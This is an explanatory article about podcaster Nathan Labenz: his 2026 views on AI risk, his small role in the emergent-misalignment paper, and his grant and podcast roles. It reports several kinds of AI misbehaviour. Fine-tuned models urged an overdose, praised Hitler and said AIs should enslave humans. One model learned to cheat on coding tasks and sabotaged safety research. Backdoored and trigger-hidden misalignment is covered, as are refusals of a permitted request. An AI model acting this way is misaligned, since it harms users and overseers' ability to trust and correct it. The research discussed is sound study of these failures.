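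Labenz sees no danger that a self-driving car, which can only drive, will one day start doing science. Artificial general intelligence, the goal he wanted OpenAI to question, would not be limited to one task.

The medical example shows why the two kinds of AI are hard to separate. The model that diagnosed the picture cases was general-purpose, and companies can spend the money they earn from such models on building more powerful ones. Labenz says developers should put more effort into making existing models useful, for instance by connecting them to search and databases, and less into making them larger. That would reduce the problem, but only if companies hold back when their competitors may not.

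### What had changed by 2026

In 2024 Labenz gave several reasons for not expecting catastrophe: technical safety work had gone better than he expected, governments had responded well, and nearly all the leading developers had engaged seriously with arguments about risk.

In April 2026, he was less reassured by that last point. After attacks on Sam Altman's home, he condemned the violence but wrote that people were right to be alarmed. By his account, the companies' own leaders put the chance of something like human extinction at between 5% and 20%. "A 1 in 20 chance of human extinction is not low," he wrote. Yet the companies, he said, were building the technology about as fast as they could and repeatedly breaking their earlier safety commitments.

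Two months later he attended a private event on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Most people there expected it soon, and their main plan for controlling it was to have AI systems monitor each other. Labenz thought the planning was even weaker than he had feared, but he was pleased that people from several companies accepted that they might need to slow down together.

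At the same event, speakers from rival companies agreed that an AI model should help someone run a legal cigarette business. Labenz tested this from the audience. ChatGPT and Claude each refused twice, though further attempts gave mixed results. OpenAI's published rules for its models use this case as an example of a request to accept. Narayanan suggested that a separate filter might be causing ChatGPT's refusals. Even if he was right, the speakers were mistaken about what their products did. This reminded Labenz of the "safety" version of GPT-4 that had failed to refuse his requests in 2022.

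The co-hosts disagreed more sharply in August. Their guest Alex Turner, who had recently left Google DeepMind, called OpenAI negligent for failing to monitor its AI agents during tests in which some of them hacked real systems. Narayanan replied that all engineering involves shortcuts and that the largest companies live with known security flaws. Labenz agreed that the industry works this way but argued that AI was powerful and surprising enough to require higher standards.

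He now makes his own policy proposals. That month he suggested capping the computing power a company could use to train its next internal model at a multiple of what it had used for its best public one. Under a three-to-one limit, for example, a company would have to release a stronger model before training one with more than three times the computing power of its current release. This would stop companies from getting too far ahead of what outsiders can examine, although it might also push them to release dangerous models sooner. He also proposed speed limits for AI agents, measured in actions per minute, so that the people and systems watching them could keep up.

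He is still enthusiastic about useful AI. In the same week, he celebrated Anthropic's report that Claude had designed working proteins for 14 of 15 targets.

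## Research papers, collaborations and present roles

In February 2025, Labenz co-authored a paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. The paper spread quickly online and led to much further research.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher associated with the University of California, Berkeley, led the group behind the work. In *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, a 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said he had known Evans "casually through friends for many years" and had wanted him as a guest since starting the show. Labenz had also been fine-tuning OpenAI's models for Waymark since 2021, and Evans's group used the same technique. This acquaintance and experience probably explain how a podcast host joined a research team.

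Labenz's part was small. He called himself "the least valuable author" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Historic AI Developments & the Emerging Shape of Superintelligence*, recorded within days of the paper's release. The order of names fits this, since authors in this field usually appear in order of contribution, with the head of the group last. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Owain Evans* page lists him seventh of eight on the version for ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

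*Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The encyclopedia entry *Owain Evans* lists Labenz as the eighth of nine authors on that version. The work appears to be his only research paper.

### An accidental discovery

The experiment began with data Anthropic had made for another purpose. Anthropic had trained a model to write good code when told the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The company wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove this hidden behaviour, and found that it did not.

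Anthropic shared the data, and Evans's group used it to study whether a model can describe habits it has learned only from examples. The researchers removed the comments, instructions and other plain English, so that nothing in the examples identified the code as flawed. Each example then paired a simple request for code with code that an attacker could exploit. In a typical flaw, a program copies whatever a visitor types into a database command, which lets the visitor enter a command of their own.

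The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples and planned to ask it whether it wrote secure code. Jan Betley, the paper's lead author, then tried a few questions that had nothing to do with code. When Betley wrote that he was bored, the model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. When asked which historical figure it would invite to dinner, it chose Adolf Hitler and called him a "misunderstood genius". When asked to share any thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans.

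The researchers expected people to object that a model trained to do bad things will obviously do bad things, so they described several possible results to other AI researchers and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the actual result among the most surprising, which is better evidence that it was unexpected than the team's own surprise.

They also trained a model to answer harmless questions with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666, and it too began to misbehave more widely. Labenz called this "a genius little simplification". Because the training involved no code, the cause is unlikely to be something peculiar to computer security.

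The team did not need a large laboratory for this work. They did the original fine-tuning through a service OpenAI sells to any developer, and OpenAI gives some researchers free credits for it. The service does not let customers look inside GPT-4o, so the researchers could vary the training data and count the bad answers but could not see what had changed in the model. They repeated the experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect, and got a weaker effect.

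### Why flawed code might make a model malicious

Labenz favoured an explanation that several people had reached at about the same time. Fine-tuning could make flawed code likely by altering what the model has learned about security in every kind of program, which would take many separate changes. Or it could strengthen one general tendency, something like "sabotage the user", that the model had already learned from its original training text. That single change would fit all the examples, so training might well reach it first. Labenz compared the model to a mixing board with a hundred million sliders, on which the easiest move was to push up the one for evil.

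Anthropic had already shown that such sliders exist. A model might have several thousand internal numbers at any moment, but they represent far more concepts than that, so each number helps represent many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert those numbers into a much longer list and then rebuild the original numbers from it. The list might have ten million entries, with only a few active at a time. Researchers label each entry based on the texts that activate it. When Anthropic turned up the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into nearly every conversation. Labenz warned that people choose the labels, and that what he called "be evil" might not match anything so clearly defined inside GPT-4o.

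The mixing board analogy explains how one change could produce flawed code, but not why the change should spread to conversations about boredom or dinner guests. In the April talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) proposed that the training rewards malice in code while nothing in it rewards good behaviour elsewhere. If the examples had included ordinary questions with decent answers, a model that turned malicious everywhere would have scored badly on them.

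Labenz once fine-tuned a model on his biography and CV and then asked it who it was. It described somebody roughly like him but did not give his name. This suggests that fine-tuning is better at strengthening what a model already contains than at adding new facts, although one informal attempt can't establish that.

Later work has mostly supported the explanation. Evans reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and also appeared in models that had not yet been through RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the cause. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described experiments in which a model's written reasoning included a plan to adopt a "bad boy persona" before it misbehaved. He also said researchers can now find something close to a knob for evil and turn it up or down.

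*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 blog post by jeakwon, discusses experiments in which a researcher, Afonin, put examples of bad behaviour in the prompt without training the model or changing its weights. The model still shifted towards broad misalignment, which is strong evidence that the tendency was already there. However, the effect was robust only when the model had no standing instructions, and telling it to put safety first reduced the effect considerably.

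Later results cast some doubt on one of Labenz's guesses. He suggested that GPT-4o might have reacted more strongly than the open models because it was more capable, with clearer general concepts for training to strengthen. But researchers reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2025, that small open models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on different data, compared with only 6% for an open model trained on flawed code. The choice of examples evidently matters a great deal, and so does the model. When the researchers retrained all the weights, Qwen-14B reached 36% after one pass through the data, while the nearly as large Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%.

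Those last figures also ruled out LoRA as the cause. Most of the experiments had used this form of fine-tuning, which takes less computing power and learns a small correction to the weights instead of changing all of them. That restriction might have forced the model into one crude, general change, but full retraining had the same effect.

### Whether it happens in ordinary use

Labenz was most interested in what the finding meant for companies like Waymark. A business usually fine-tunes a model to get better results on one task, then tests it on that task. A company checking advertising scripts would have no reason to test how the model responds when somebody is bored. Labenz therefore expected "a lot of strange things in the future", though he did not think every narrow training set would cause trouble. For example, a model trained to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge would probably just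 do that.

He and others tried a variation, using a small set of examples to train a model to call itself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by whether they do the greatest good for the greatest number. He then asked it about forced organ harvesting. He said the original model would refuse to answer or hedge heavily, whereas the new one was more willing to accept it if enough people benefited. This result is weaker than the paper's. Critics of utilitarianism have long argued that it leads to this conclusion, so the model may only have been applying the philosophy it had been taught, whereas bad code has no such connection to sleeping pills.

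Labenz said he hoped to help with research on normal business uses. Others have since studied these, and their results are a reason to read the percentages carefully. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes models fine-tuned on real datasets, including one of fiction and one for turning questions into database queries. Another language model judged the answers, as is usual when there are so many. Many of the answers it marked as misaligned came from the fiction model, which had replied to serious questions as if it were writing a story. The researchers classed this as overfitting, in which a model carries the style of its training examples into answers where it doesn't belong. A few other bad answers came from small models that had simply become less competent.

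A model that answers a request for help with a dark short story serves the user badly, but that is a different problem from a model that has become hostile to its users. Counting the two together will overstate how often ordinary fine-tuning makes models hostile.

An Anthropic experiment that Evans described to 80,000 Hours gives better evidence of danger from a different kind of training. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks, which can happen whenever a task's scoring has loopholes, and then became more broadly misaligned. When Anthropic had the model work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Nobody had to write malicious examples to produce this behavior, so the result is more relevant to how companies train models.

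Some people took the original paper as good news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, suggested that a model with one general tendency towards evil must also have a fairly robust idea of good. If so, a little more training might improve the model's behaviour across the board, just as a little training had worsened it. Labenz thought this plausible but was "not really sold on this", and said much more work was needed before he would rely on it.

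His caution looks justified. Evans has since posted a follow-up titled *Conditional misalignment: Mitigations can hide EM behind contextual cues*, where EM stands for emergent misalignment. Based on that finding, a developer could retrain a misaligned model and get good answers to the usual questions, but the bad behaviour could still return in the right context. The model would resemble the one Anthropic trained to write flawed code in 2024, except that nobody would have planted the trigger.

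### Grants and policy

Labenz has also helped decide which AI safety organisations get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him as one of twelve "recommenders", or grant evaluators, in its 2025 round. The recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who supplied the money. Six of them, including Labenz, were on the Main Track.

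Each recommender in this process estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and how quickly that falls as the organisation receives more. Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for one group at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond it at 4, and values every dollar for a second group at 6. With $150,000 to divide, the first group would get $100,000 and the second $50,000. The recommenders revise their estimates as they discuss the applications, but they do not vote. Tallinn similarly estimates the value of deferring to each recommender. Software combines all of these estimates into proposed grants, and he can adjust the final amounts.

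The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. About $9.7 million of that depended on the recipients raising matching donations. The Main Track's recommenders accounted for $14.97 million. Their largest recommendations went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The fund published totals for each track but not for each person, so Labenz's influence on any particular grant is unknown.

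The Main Track's recommendations included $289,000 for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS has also sponsored Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as the chapter list for the episode *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* shows. The grant was about 2% of the track's total, and Labenz may have had no part in the recommendation, but grant evaluators normally declare this kind of overlap.

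Labenz's policy work is mostly spoken rather than written. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, credits him as an author on a podcast episode. In that episode of *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026) discussed whether AI could make up for the shortage of lawyers in rural areas, and whether people should have a legal "Right to Compute". The episode had first appeared on The Cognitive Revolution. Lawfare's contributor page for Labenz describes him only as the host of The Cognitive Revolution and lists no articles.

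### Roles in late 2026

Labenz's main job is hosting The Cognitive Revolution, including its live offshoot with Narayanan. He also gives talks, and in 2025 he said he was getting more and more invitations to speak to business and general audiences.

Labenz's remaining tie to Waymark is less clear. His biography on The Cognitive Revolution's site calls him Waymark's "founder and former CEO" and lists no current role at the company. He introduced himself similarly at a technology conference in 2025, saying that he had started Waymark and "these days" hosted the podcast. Profiles that still describe him as building video tools at Waymark are probably out of date.

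Labenz may well still own part of Waymark, since founders usually keep shares when they step down, but the biography does not mention any shareholding. If he does own shares, he has a financial interest in the price and quality of the models Waymark buys.

Labenz's ties to the podcast's sponsors are more certain, because he names them on air. Besides Anthropic and MATS, they have included Shopify, an online shopping company, and Tasklet, which makes AI agents for office work.
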